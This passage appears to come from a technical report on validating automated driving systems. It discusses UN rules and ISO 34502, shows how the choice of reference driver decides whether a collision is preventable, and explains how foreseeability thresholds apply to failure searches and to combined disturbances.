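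A broader set of UN rules now covers automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, and that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The credibility requirement makes question 3 a legal duty. A GlobalAutoRegs entry lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new rules.

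The international standard ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) gives guidance for evaluating automated driving in test scenarios. It applies to limited-access highways and, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO 34502* (2022), excludes misuse and cybersecurity. It may therefore not cover a driver who presses both pedals or an attacker who falsifies a position signal, so the tester has to cover these cases some other way.

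Whether a collision is preventable depends on the driver used for comparison. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 10 metres per second slower. A driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared after one second closes 17 metres of the gap and avoids a collision, but one who brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds would need 22 metres and would collide. Neither search makes this comparison, so the tester has to add the reference driver and state its reaction time.

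Both searches can use foreseeability as a threshold. A tester searching for the worst violation can limit the inputs to the foreseeable range and then count every preventable failure within it, however rare. A tester searching for the most likely failure can check whether that failure is too unlikely to be foreseeable. If it is, and the search found the true maximum, every other individual failure is too unlikely as well. But many unlikely failures can add up to a foreseeable event, so the tester also needs to know the total probability of failure.

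The hardest cases to judge are combinations of disturbances. In the drift example, a gust below −3.5 metres occurs once in 4,300 runs, which is foreseeable, and so does an equally large sensor error. The two occur together once in 18 million runs if they are independent. An input set that allows each will also allow the pair, while a likelihood threshold of one in a million runs would exclude it. The regulation's wording doesn't settle whether the pair counts as foreseeable. Testers should choose an interpretation before they search, because after finding a strange failure it is tempting to conclude that nobody could have foreseen it.
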